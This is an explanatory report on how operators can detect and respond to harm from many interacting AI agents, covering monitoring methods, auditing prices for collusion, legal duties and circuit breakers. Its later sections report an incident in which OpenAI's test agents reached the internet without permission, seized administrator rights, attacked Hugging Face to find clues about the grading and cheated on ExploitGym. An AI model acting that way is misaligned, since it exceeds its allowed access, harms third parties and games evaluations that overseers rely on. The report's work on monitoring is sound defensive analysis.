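The fifty wholesalers are in an open environment if they buy from many suppliers through different websites and by email. No shared platform handles the orders, so nobody has the full set. Nobody has the authority to give every agent an identity either. A commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents, but nobody does this for agents that people host themselves. Websites once had a similar problem with encryption certificates, which a free service called Let's Encrypt largely solved. Nobody has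 yet built the equivalent for agents, and a voluntary scheme would cover only the agents whose owners joined. The department's summary says its map of controls shows, among other things, "where nobody currently is" positioned to act.

A few companies see more than any wholesaler does. If thirty of the fifty purchasing agents ran on one vendor's model, its logs would contain the same steel report thirty times in a week, followed by thirty proposals for larger orders. The vendor would have to search its customers' confidential records to notice this, and it still wouldn't know what the other twenty had ordered. Payment networks also have a partial view. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. But a payment of $8,800 doesn't show how many boxes of bolts the agent bought.

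### Tracing one agent to its owner

Without a shared identity system, investigators can sometimes find an agent's owner afterwards, but Chocron and colleagues explain why this is hard. The people an agent affects can see what it does but not whose account it runs on. The model vendor can see the account but has no view of what the agent does in the outside world. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its own evaluation. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic, so the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

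Chocron and colleagues propose a way to make that connection quickly:

1. An authorised body, such as a platform's abuse team, places a unique code in something the agent will read. It could be an invented reference number in a support message.
2. It notes when the agent reads the code.
3. It asks model vendors to search their logs for the code within a few moments of that time.
4. The vendor that finds it can warn or suspend the account, or pass the result to the authorised body.

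In their tests, the method recovered every code they had planted in conversations and server responses, as long as the agent's owner wasn't filtering its inputs. It can't trace agents whose owners run the model on their own machines. It also works only if someone already suspects a particular agent, which makes it more useful for investigating harassment than for investigating the bolt shortage, where no single agent stands out.

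### Competitors, secrets and private lives

Sellers who share an interaction record with each other could cause the harm that the record is meant to help detect. In 1992, the European Commission prohibited an exchange in which eight tractor suppliers in the United Kingdom shared detailed figures on one another's sales, and the EU's courts upheld the decision. The exchange covered sales, not prices, but the Commission objected because the figures would let each supplier in such a concentrated market see what its rivals were doing and respond.

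Agents could make this problem worse. In the pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues, collusion was much weaker when one agent had less data on its rival's past prices. The joined log would give the sellers' agents that data if they could read it. Sellers should therefore send their logs to someone who doesn't compete with them, which makes a marketplace that also sells its own bolts a poor choice. In return, they should get at most a warning or old, combined figures.

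The sellers would also worry about trade secrets, since their logs reveal their costs and how their agents set prices. Cryptography can reduce what they have to disclose. The department describes methods that let an agent prove it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its balance. In principle, Seller A could use such methods to prove that its cost hadn't changed since Friday without revealing that the cost was $10. This works best when the investigator already knows what to ask, but someone looking for a new kind of pattern would want the full log.

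Privacy creates the same tension. If every company replaces a customer's name with the same code, an investigator can follow that customer across sessions without knowing who it is. But enough purchases and appointments will often identify the person anyway. EU data protection law requires a specific purpose for collecting personal data and limits how long a company may keep it. Both rules are hard to satisfy when the purpose is to find patterns nobody has thought of yet. A company also can't take data back once another organisation has it. A log of bolt prices contains little personal information, so marketplaces are a much easier place to start than chatbots.

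### How much to keep

A record of prices alone takes up little space. If a marketplace has 10,000 selling agents and each changes 100 prices a minute, there are 1.44 billion price changes a day. At 200 bytes each, they fill about 290 gigabytes a day, or 53 terabytes in six months, which a large marketplace can easily afford to store. Adding 20 kilobytes of the agent's reasoning to each record would make the total about a hundred times as large.

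The marketplace can save space by choosing 1% of the products at random and keeping every event for those products, which preserves each chain of responses. Keeping a random 1% of all events would take about the same space but destroy the patterns. The chance of keeping both Seller A's first price rise and Seller B's response would be 1 in 10,000, and the chance of keeping all four price rises would be 1 in 100 million. Sampling by product would still miss an arrangement in which one seller leads on bolts and the other on nails, so the marketplace might keep all prices and store the agents' reasoning only for the sampled products.

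Snapshots can hide which seller changed its price first. A snapshot at half past each hour would show both sellers at $12, then both at $13, then both at $14.

### Who has a duty to look

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act is the closest legal match to emergent harm in the European Union. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including several large marketplaces. At least once a year, these companies must assess systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of their services, including their algorithms. The large marketplaces must therefore look for such risks even if nobody has attacked them and every seller has followed the rules.

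The article limits which harms count. It lists illegal content and harmful effects on fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, children and personal wellbeing, among others. High prices might qualify because the listed rights include consumer protection, but the article doesn't specifically mention agents that coordinate prices. A shortage of bolts probably doesn't qualify, and a marketplace for building supplies is unlikely to have the required 45 million users anyway. Most of the listed harms count only if they are actual or foreseeable, so a company could argue that it had no duty to consider a pattern nobody had seen before.

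Article 40 of the same law lets regulators require these large platforms to give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks, although a platform can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets. The researchers get one platform's records, but not the sellers' private logs.

The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. These systems must log events automatically, and companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Providers must also monitor the systems after release and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems, which is very close to monitoring interaction patterns. But agents that price or order bolts aren't normally high-risk under the Act, and in 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which were originally due to start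 in August 2026.

The Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks. It defines those risks in terms of a model's high-impact capabilities, so the assessment is likely to start from what one model can do. Neither law requires the fifty wholesalers or anyone else to combine the wholesalers' records.

### The Accountability Horizon

Even with a joined log, a regulator may want to know whom to hold responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that for some groups of people and AI agents there can be no acceptable answer. They set four requirements for dividing up responsibility for an outcome:

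1. Only those whose actions affected the outcome can bear responsibility for it.
2. Nobody's share can exceed the probability of the outcome, given what they did and what they knew at the time.
3. At least one share must be more than trivial.
4. The shares must add up to 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that contain at least one person and one AI agent. Each agent's autonomy score is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, multiplied by how much of what it believes cannot be learned from the supervisor's own information. Let Λ be the lowest score in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. The shares of *n* participants can then add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

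The two sellers' agents don't qualify by themselves, because their loop contains no person. Suppose a manager at Seller A watches Seller B's prices and adjusts A's agent in response. The loop now has three members, and the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. If Λ is 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so the three together bear at most 0.9 and at least 0.1 is left unassigned.

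The proof needs three more assumptions. Each AI agent's behaviour must combine a part that follows human wishes with a part that doesn't. Participants must have some ability to foresee an outcome if and only if their actions affect it. The feedback must also settle into a single stable state, which excludes runaway loops, where accountability is arguably needed most.

The second requirement is the hardest to accept. A driver who looks at a phone might have a one in a thousand chance of hitting someone on that trip. If the driver does hit someone, this requirement limits the driver's responsibility to a thousandth, and most of the rest would belong to nobody, even though no AI was involved. Courts generally ask whether a danger was reasonably foreseeable, and they don't cap liability at the probability of harm.

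The limit of 1 − Λ also fails for common outcomes. If the two sellers' prices end up level on nine days out of ten, the manager can predict this with 90% confidence from experience, without understanding either agent. If Λ is 0.7, the theorem would limit that confidence to 30%. An earlier step in the paper's appendix accounts for how often an outcome normally happens, but the main proof leaves this out.

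Tibebu and Shemtaga mostly give examples that fall below their own threshold. A hospital with three AI systems has a Λ of 0.175 and a group of trading agents has a Λ of 0.621, while the threshold for both is 0.667. The trading group crosses the threshold only after they raise its agents' autonomy. They also simulated 3,000 random groups, but acknowledge that these simulations test only the model's internal consistency.

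They conclude that more transparency can't solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy, but under their definition transparency lowers autonomy. An agent that scores 0.9 for unapproved action and 0.8 for private beliefs has a total of 0.72, which is above the threshold for a loop of three. If a shared record showed the manager enough to lower the 0.8 to 0.7, the total would fall to 0.63. The manager would need that record before acting, since a log that arrives a month later can't improve foresight.

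The impossibility also disappears if a group can be responsible as a group, as Tibebu and Shemtaga accept. Courts already do something similar when they hold several defendants jointly liable for a harm that can't be divided between them. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources concludes that when harm comes from many individually reasonable actions, investigators can attribute it only to the participating agents together. It suggests making people responsible for particular roles in advance, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding one decisive actor afterwards. On the bolt marketplace, the rules could make the operator responsible for watching prices and each seller responsible for producing its log when the operator asks.

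## How a harmful pattern is told from an ordinary one

A marketplace that must monitor its sellers' prices will record a huge number of price rises, nearly all for ordinary reasons. The operator needs a test that picks out the few worth investigating. Any test will miss some harm and raise some false alarms, and when harm is rare, the false alarms can easily outnumber the correct ones.

### When most alarms are false

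Statisticians call the share of cases that are harmful before anyone applies a test the base rate. In the disempowerment study by Sharma and colleagues, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Suppose a company has a test that flags 95% of these conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On 1.3 million conversations, it would produce these results:

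| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 12,990 | 1,286,010 | 1,299,000 |
| Total | 13,940 | 1,286,060 | 1,300,000 |

Only 950 of the 13,940 alarms, about 7%, are correct. The test catches 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones, but there are 1,299 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so false alarms far outnumber correct ones.

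Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these severe cases among them. The same test would also raise about a million false alarms a day. If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, the company would need more than 11,000 full-time reviewers. Conversations in which action distortion had visibly already happened were rarer still, at 0.018% of the total, and fewer than 2% of alarms about them would be correct.

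If 1 in 1,300 conversations is harmful, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.07% for half the alarms to be right. It could also run a second test on everything the first one flags. If the second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 87% of the remaining alarms would be right, and the company would still catch about 90% of the harmful conversations. But two tests often make the same mistakes. For example, a novelist writing a conspiracy thriller with Claude's help could easily set off both.

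The base rate is also uncertain because it came from an automatic rater. If the rater wrongly labeled 0.04% of all conversations as severe, more than half of the severe cases it found would be mistakes.

### Summarising the summaries

Sumers and colleagues developed a method called hierarchical summarisation to monitor Claude's ability to operate a computer, which Anthropic released in October 2024. It works as follows:

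1. A language model summarises each interaction. The original may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (the pieces of text or image that a model processes), and the summary contains a few hundred. It records what the user wanted, what happened in the real world and details such as the language used.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report cites representative interactions.
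3. The model assigns the report to a harm tier, using written guidance with examples for each tier.
4. Staff read the most worrying reports. If a reviewer agrees that a report suggests a violation, the reviewer checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

A click farm becomes visible in the second step, when hundreds of summaries from one account all describe clicks on adverts.

In results published in February 2025, human raters judged 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough for a decision about harm, and 98% complete enough. These figures measure the quality of the summaries, not how many harmful users the system found. At 96% accuracy, a report that draws on 500 interactions would include about 20 inaccurate summaries. Those errors would hardly matter when identifying a click farm, because the other 480 summaries show the same pattern, but they could matter a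 lot when identifying a leak that depends on one email.

Sumers and colleagues also compared the harm tiers with the reviewers' judgments, but didn't publish the results. Since reviewers opened the original interactions only when a report looked suspicious, they would have had trouble noticing a harm that the report left out. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour they found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

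An outside test found that hierarchical summarisation had a modest benefit. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall, and had other language models monitor them. The monitors detected between 58% and 87% of the tasks, depending on the agent and the monitor. In the first version of the paper, hierarchical summarisation improved detection by 3.9 percentage points. A revised version reports gains of up to 13%, with a newer monitor benefiting more.

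The CUAHarm benchmark is a weak test of the method's main strength, because each task is a single attempt of at most 15 steps, while a report on a user can cover hundreds of interactions. The benchmark also measures only how many harmful tasks a monitor detects, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. Without a false-positive rate, a company can't work out how many of its alarms would be right.

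CUAHarm also reports that one monitor detected 75.0% of an agent's harmful tasks when it could read the instruction and the agent's reasoning, and 63.9% when it had only the actions. In one task, an agent copied photographs into an upload folder. The monitor flagged this when it could read the instruction, which said to do it "stealthily", but classified it as ordinary file management when it had only the commands. When no one intends harm, the instruction contains no such word, so reading it may help much less.

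In newer work, Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, compared three ways to detect a user who collects the parts of something harmful over several sessions:

| What the detector considers | Harmful cases found |
|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% |
| An inventory of what the user has obtained so far | 75.0% |

For the inventory, experts first list the components of each harm they want to detect. A language model marks which components each session produced. The system adds these to the user's list and flags the user when the list contains enough components of any one harm. This is similar to checking for Spera's dangerous combinations, but it uses what the user has obtained instead of what they could reach.

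Most of the improvement came from considering earlier sessions at all. The difference between 72% and 75% is small for a test with 336 scenarios. The inventory records only whether a component has appeared, so repeated messages can't crowd out the evidence, but the inventory also can't distinguish one click from 3,000.

The detector that used the 20 messages was right in 94.5% of its alarms, but Isak and Dressman tested it on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. If 1 in 1,300 cases were harmful, only about 1.3% of its alarms would be right.

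### Adding up small changes

Summaries suit behaviour that people would describe in words. For a price, a number of orders or the length of a queue, arithmetic on the numbers takes less work. A sequential test does this arithmetic as the data arrive, and after each new number it either raises an alarm or continues. One of the best known is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for inspecting factory output.

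Suppose a box of bolts on the marketplace normally costs $12 on average, and the daily average has a standard deviation of $0.40, so it is usually within $0.40 of that. The operator wants to notice a lasting rise of $0.40. An alarm for any day above $13.20 would rarely go off by mistake, but it would also rarely detect such a small rise. CUSUM instead keeps a running total. If *p*ₜ is the price on day *t*, the total is:

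*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *p*ₜ − 12.20)

The figure of $12.20 is halfway between the normal price and the raised one. Prices above it increase the total and prices below it reduce the total, which never falls below zero, so a cheap month can't hide a later rise. Suppose the operator sets the alarm at 1.60, which is four standard deviations:

| Day | Price | Price minus $12.20 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
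| 1 | $12.30 | +0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | $11.80 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | $12.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | $12.50 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | $12.40 | +0.20 | 0.50 |
| 6 | $12.70 | +0.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 | $12.30 | +0.10 | 1.10 |
| 8 | $12.60 | +0.40 | 1.50 |
| 9 | $12.50 | +0.30 | 1.80, alarm |

No price in the table is above $12.70, and each would look normal by itself.

If daily prices are independent and follow a bell curve, this test raises a false alarm about once every 340 days and takes about 8 days to detect a rise of $0.40. With the limit at 2.00, false alarms come about once every 930 days, and detection takes about 10 days. Even then, a marketplace that tests 10,000 products would get about 11 false alarms a day. It would probably get more in practice, because each day's price usually resembles the previous day's.

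Sequential tests can also combine weak evidence until it overcomes a low base rate, as long as the evidence appears at different rates in harmful and harmless accounts. Suppose 80% of requests from harmful accounts give no reason, compared with 70% of requests from harmless accounts. Each request without a reason multiplies the odds that the account is harmful by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. Each request with a reason multiplies them by 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. After about 270 independent requests from a harmful account, the odds will typically have grown a thousandfold. If 1 in 1,300 accounts is harmful, this raises the probability from less than 0.1% to about 43%, and another 270 requests typically raise it to about 99.9%.

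CUSUM doesn't distinguish price rises caused by higher costs from other price rises, but an operator with a joined log could apply it to each seller's price minus its cost. Other problems are harder to fix. Sellers that kept prices high from their first day would never set off the alarm, because there would be no rise to detect. A slow enough rise would also go undetected if the operator recalculated the normal price every month, because the normal price would rise with it.

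### Auditing prices without proving intent

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test that calculates how much more a seller could have earned by charging a different price, given its rivals' prices at the time. The test doesn't need a period of normal prices for comparison.

On the day when both sellers on the bolt marketplace charged $14, each sold 50 boxes that had cost $10 apiece, so Seller A earned $200. If customers always choose the cheaper seller, A could have charged $13.90, sold 100 boxes and earned $390. The difference of $190 is A's regret for that day. A competing seller would probably have cut its price to earn the extra money, but a colluding seller doesn't, because its rival would respond by cutting prices too. The calculation deliberately leaves out this response by holding the rival's price fixed, so regret is large when only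 the threat of retaliation keeps prices high. If both sellers had charged $10.10, cutting the price by ten cents would have left A with no profit.

The full definition covers many days. Let *c* be the seller's cost, *p*ₜ its price on day *t*, and *x*ₜ(*p*) the number of boxes it would have sold that day at price *p*. Let σ be a rule that replaces each price with another, such as "charge $13.90 whenever you charged $14". Over *T* days, the seller's calibrated regret is the largest value that any such rule can give to:

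(1/*T*) × Σ [(σ(*p*ₜ) − *c*) × *x*ₜ(σ(*p*ₜ)) − (*p*ₜ − *c*) × *x*ₜ(*p*ₜ)]

The seller passes if this is close to zero.

A simpler test would compare the seller's earnings with what it would have earned at the best single price, but some collusion would pass this test. Hartline and colleagues give an example with prices on a scale from 0 to 1. Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise customers who won't pay much, so it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would have earned Seller 1 more, because it would lose the benefit of treating the two groups differently. But Seller 1 would have earned more by charging the second group 0.60 instead of 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this.

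The audit doesn't flag prices just because they are similar. Hotels in a business district may all charge more during the week because demand is higher, and each hotel can do this with no regret. A test that checked only whether prices move together would flag these hotels.

The audit also doesn't require evidence of intent. In the United States, tacit collusion alone is not illegal, and courts generally look for an explicit agreement, partly because they can't see why a seller chose its price. Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators require every pricing algorithm to pass the audit. They consider it acceptable that an algorithm could fail merely for setting prices badly, without having colluded, because known algorithms can achieve low regret whatever their rivals do.

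The auditor has to estimate how many boxes Seller A would have sold at $13.90. The 2024 version relies on the algorithm choosing its prices partly at random and recording the chance of each one. If the algorithm charges $13.90 on 5% of days, the auditor multiplies the sales on those days by twenty to estimate what it would have sold by always charging that price. The algorithm must give every possible price some chance of being chosen, which many sellers would dislike. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes this requirement by assuming the highest regret consistent with the data. Competitive sellers that avoid certain prices can still pass.

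The auditor also needs at least a rough idea of the seller's costs. The audit takes a range of plausible costs and uses whichever gives the lowest regret. If the range for a box of bolts is $9 to $11, Seller A's regret at $14 is at least $140 a day, so it fails. If the regulator accepts costs of up to $13.80, A passes, because at that cost it would earn $10 a day at either $14 or $13.90. The 2025 paper found the same problem in simulations of sellers using Q-learning, a much simpler learning algorithm than a language model. The sellers' high prices failed the audit when the range of costs was narrow but passed when it was wide. The joined log would mostly solve this problem, since it includes the supplier's message that a box costs $10.

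Apart from cost data, the auditor needs only one seller's records, so competitors don't have to share theirs. But the method detects only harm in which someone gives up an immediate gain. In the bolt shortage, each purchasing agent did well for its company by ordering a little extra, whatever the other forty-nine did, so an audit of the fifty buyers could find no regret.

### What a monitor can enforce

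All these methods look for evidence that something may be wrong. Stopping a system before it breaks a rule is more demanding, because the monitor has to decide from what has happened so far. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out in 2000 which rules a monitor could enforce by watching a program's steps and halting it when the next step would break a rule. Such a rule must meet these conditions:

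1. It judges each run of the program by itself, without reference to other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
3. Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Access control meets all of these, because the record up to a forbidden action is enough to show the violation. So does the rule that the calendar agent may not send email after reading the calendar. A rule that nobody may be denied a resource forever doesn't meet them all, because someone who has waited a year might still get it tomorrow. Schneider notes that a maximum waiting time solves this, since a finite record can show that someone has waited longer than the limit.

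Adding a deadline makes other vague aims testable too. No day's stock record can disprove "bolts will eventually be back in stock", but two weeks without bolts would disprove "bolts will be back in stock within two weeks". Hartline and colleagues define non-collusion as regret that approaches zero over an unlimited number of rounds, which no finite record could disprove, so their audit tests whether regret is below a set level after a set number of rounds.

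Some rules fail the first condition because they depend on several runs. Schneider's example is information flow, meaning whether outsiders can infer a secret from what they observe. Suppose an agent sends an email about a moved meeting. Whether it reveals a medical appointment depends on what the agent would have written if the appointment had been with a plumber. If the two emails would be the same, colleagues can't tell from the email which kind of appointment it was. A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending email after reading the calendar.

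*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a theory of such rules. A trace is the record of one run, and an ordinary property is a set of permitted traces. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted sets of traces, so it can allow a trace as part of one set and forbid it as part of another.

One of their examples is a rule that a system's average response time over all runs must be at most one second. Suppose four runs with one response each take 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2 seconds. The average is about 0.9 seconds, so the system complies. If the first three had taken 0.9 seconds each, the average would be about 1.2 seconds and the system would break the rule. The two-second run is the same in both cases, so a monitor that examined only that run couldn't determine whether the system complied.

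A joined log removes the part of this problem that comes from keeping separate records. Clarkson and Schneider point out that a rule about several systems can become a rule about one larger system, whose state at each moment combines the states of all the others. The joined log of the fifty wholesalers would be one run of that larger system. "No more than 105,000 boxes a week in total" would then be a rule about a single run, and the order that went over the limit would be an identifiable violation. The effect on other rules varies:

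| Rule | Enforceable with separate logs? | Enforceable with a joined log? |
|---|---|---|
| The calendar agent sends no email after reading the calendar | Yes | Yes |
| The warehouse never has both loading bays closed | No | Yes |
| Fifty wholesalers order at most 105,000 boxes a week in total | No | Yes |
| Bolts will eventually be back in stock | No | No, unless the rule sets a deadline |
| Seller B's price doesn't depend on Seller A's | No | No, because this requires comparing several runs |

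Enforcing a rule also requires the ability to block an action. A monitor that receives the log but can't block an order can only report the violation.

A monitor can't check the last rule in the table because the log contains only what happened. If Seller B raised its price after Seller A did, the log doesn't show what B would have charged if A had kept its price at $12. With a longer log, an investigator could compare days when A raised its price with similar days when it didn't. The comparison would be fairest if A's algorithm chose its prices partly at random, as the 2024 regret audit requires. Even then, the evidence would be statistical, and a monitor couldn't use it to block one particular price rise with certainty.

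Comparing runs also takes more storage and computing power. A monitor for ordinary properties can usually discard a run's trace after checking it, but according to *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021), a monitor for hyperproperties has to keep earlier traces and repeatedly check the growing set. If a rule compares runs two at a time, 1,000 runs give about 500,000 pairs and 10,000 runs give about 50 million.

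How hard this is depends partly on how the traces arrive. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) distinguishes a parallel model, in which a fixed number of traces arrive together, from a sequential one, in which traces arrive one after another with no known limit on their number. Live logs from fifty wholesalers would fit the parallel model, while a chatbot's sessions fit the sequential one. For the sequential case, *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) gives a way to reduce the number of traces a monitor has to store.

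### Harms that nobody has described

A sceptic could object that the methods work only for harms someone has already thought of, because otherwise there seems to be no pattern to look for. The operator tested the price of bolts because it was worried about prices, and Isak and Dressman acknowledge that their inventory can't detect a harm unless an expert has listed its components.

Hierarchical summarisation offers a partial answer, because the instructions tell the model to flag obviously harmful use even if it isn't on the list. Sumers and colleagues report that it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which their list didn't cover. But the model probably recognised the danger because people have written a lot about explosives, so this is weak evidence that it would notice a harm that is new to everyone, especially one made up of ordinary-looking actions.

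A company could instead look for anything unusual, which doesn't require a description of any harm. It might track 1,000 quantities, such as message lengths, error rates and the number of agents reading the same document, and investigate whenever one of them left its past range. But if each quantity had a 1% chance of a false alarm each day, the company would get about ten false alarms a day, and many real changes would have harmless causes, such as a public holiday or a popular new product. New kinds of harm are probably rare among new kinds of behaviour, so the base-rate problem would be severe.

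Measuring outcomes is usually more promising. People can often list what they don't want to lose even when they can't foresee how they might lose it, which is why STPA starts with losses. An operator that runs CUSUM on the number of building sites waiting for bolts would notice a shortage whether it came from a steel report, a strike or agents all copying one another. The regret audit also works without anyone knowing how the sellers came to collude. However, harm has usually begun by the time an outcome changes, so measuring outcomes can limit a new kind of harm but can't prevent its first appearance.

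Monitoring also helps only if someone measures the right outcome. The developers of the healthcare model that used costs as a stand-in for medical need could have monitored costs every day without finding anything wrong.

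## Acting on a pattern in time

Measuring an outcome limits harm only if someone responds while some of the harm can still be prevented. In the summer of 2026, people at OpenAI noticed parts of a dangerous pattern weeks before it ended in an attack on another company. OpenAI interrupted the agents' tests in early July but restarted them before the attack began.

### From a note to an attack

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of routine training and testing. OpenAI gave the agents separate tasks, meant most of them to work in isolation and never told them to coordinate. It let them install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran, using a shared login.

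In May, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents didn't need a security flaw to do this, because their shared login already let them write there. Checking each action separately would not have stopped any of the notes.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
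|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first note | – |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, one team noticed some of the messages and internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | Traced a network alert to agents using Artifactory as a message board during a test, and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it stopped working | Opened a security incident, rebuilt Artifactory and restarted the tests |
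| 8 July | Started a new message board | – |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | – |
| 16–17 July | – | Learned from Hugging Face's public announcement that it had been hacked, and asked whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator rights over an OpenAI research cluster | Followed up a security alert, stopped the tests and discovered the link to Hugging Face |

The July agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the new board were among those 198. Many agents were looking for a way to cheat, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the grading worked.

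Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes. Their estimates of the overall scale are probably more reliable than the account of any one agent's motives.

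Breaking into a company is recognisably harmful, so the attack wasn't emergent harm as defined earlier. The first notes came much closer to that definition, since an agent that asks its colleagues for a missing file is usually being sensible. Somebody had to decide whether the growing number of such requests was reason enough to stop a test.

### Warnings that reached the wrong people

The incident is a weak test of monitoring, because OpenAI ran these evaluations without the monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of misconduct. Anderson describes this as a deliberate choice. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so an unfamiliar kind of misconduct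 would be a harder test.

Ordinary security alerts were still running and went off on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. The case is therefore better evidence about how people respond to warnings than about whether a monitor can produce them.

One team had seen message-board activity in late May, and the 27 June responders also knew about the board. But the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know that it existed or why it mattered. They repaired the broken package service by removing the shared login from new work, blocking the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, and rebuilding the service, which happened to erase the board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board. The leaders would have had a reason to look for a second board if they had known about the first.

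Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely agrees, and writes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. Hindsight makes such signs look clearer than they were. A company that launches tens of thousands of agents at once will see plenty of odd behaviour that leads to no harm.

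### The Flash Crash and a five-second pause

A circuit breaker can act even if nobody has connected the signs. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment firm was using a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. These are contracts whose value follows an index of US shares. According to a report that two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published that September, the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This increased the volume, so the program sold faster. The price fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes.

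At 2:45:28 pm, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in these futures for five seconds. It was designed to do this when the orders already waiting would push the price outside a preset range. Buyers returned during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

The software needed only the waiting orders and a limit. It didn't have to work out who had started the fall or whether anyone had broken a rule.

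The 2010 flash crash, which people often cite as harm from interacting algorithms, also involved a malicious input. That day, the London trader Navinder Singh Sarao placed very large sell orders that he planned to cancel, a practice called spoofing that is meant to mislead other traders about supply or demand. US authorities charged him in 2015, and the next year he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing. How much he contributed to the crash is disputed, partly because he had switched off his spoofing program shortly before the steepest part of the fall.

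The circuit breaker's pause was the right response to a collapsing price, whether the cause was a crime, a badly designed selling program or both. The exchange would have had to wait about five years to find out the cause.

The pause covered only one market, however, and many individual shares kept falling. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. A single event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, though the timing makes it likely.

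OpenAI's interruption in early July lasted about two days but helped much less than the five-second pause in the futures market. That pause gave buyers time to return, which changed the conditions that had been driving the price down. OpenAI's agents went back to tasks that no model had ever solved, with access to the same kind of shared service. The repairs had closed some routes, but the agents had as much reason as before to look for others.

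### Choosing a response

A pause is one of several ways to respond to a pattern. The speeds below are rough and depend on how well a company has prepared:

| Response | Speed | Main cost | What someone has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Immediate once in place | Slows honest users too | What to count and how much is normal |
| Pause | Seconds if automatic | Useful work stops | That something may be wrong |
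| Isolating a shared channel | Minutes to hours | Honest users lose the channel | Which channel matters |
| Rollback | Hours to days | Good work since the last saved copy is lost | When the trouble started and what it affected |
| Varying the models | Weeks or longer | Testing and maintaining several models | That the agents' similarity is part of the problem |
| Human review | Minutes to hours for each case | Staff time, and harm that continues meanwhile | Enough context to judge the case |

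Rate limits work best against harm that comes from volume. The agents that flooded a job queue with 30 requests a second would have caused little trouble at one a minute. Limits do less to stop agents from conversing. At OpenAI, 1,200 agents sent 70,000 messages and files in a little more than five days, or about 11 a day each. Few companies would set a limit that low on a service that agents need for their work. A limit might also have prevented the 4 July overload that brought in the security team.

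On the bolt marketplace, a limit of one price change a day would only have delayed the two sellers' rise to $14 until Tuesday. That could still be useful if the operator spent the extra day finding out whether costs had gone up.

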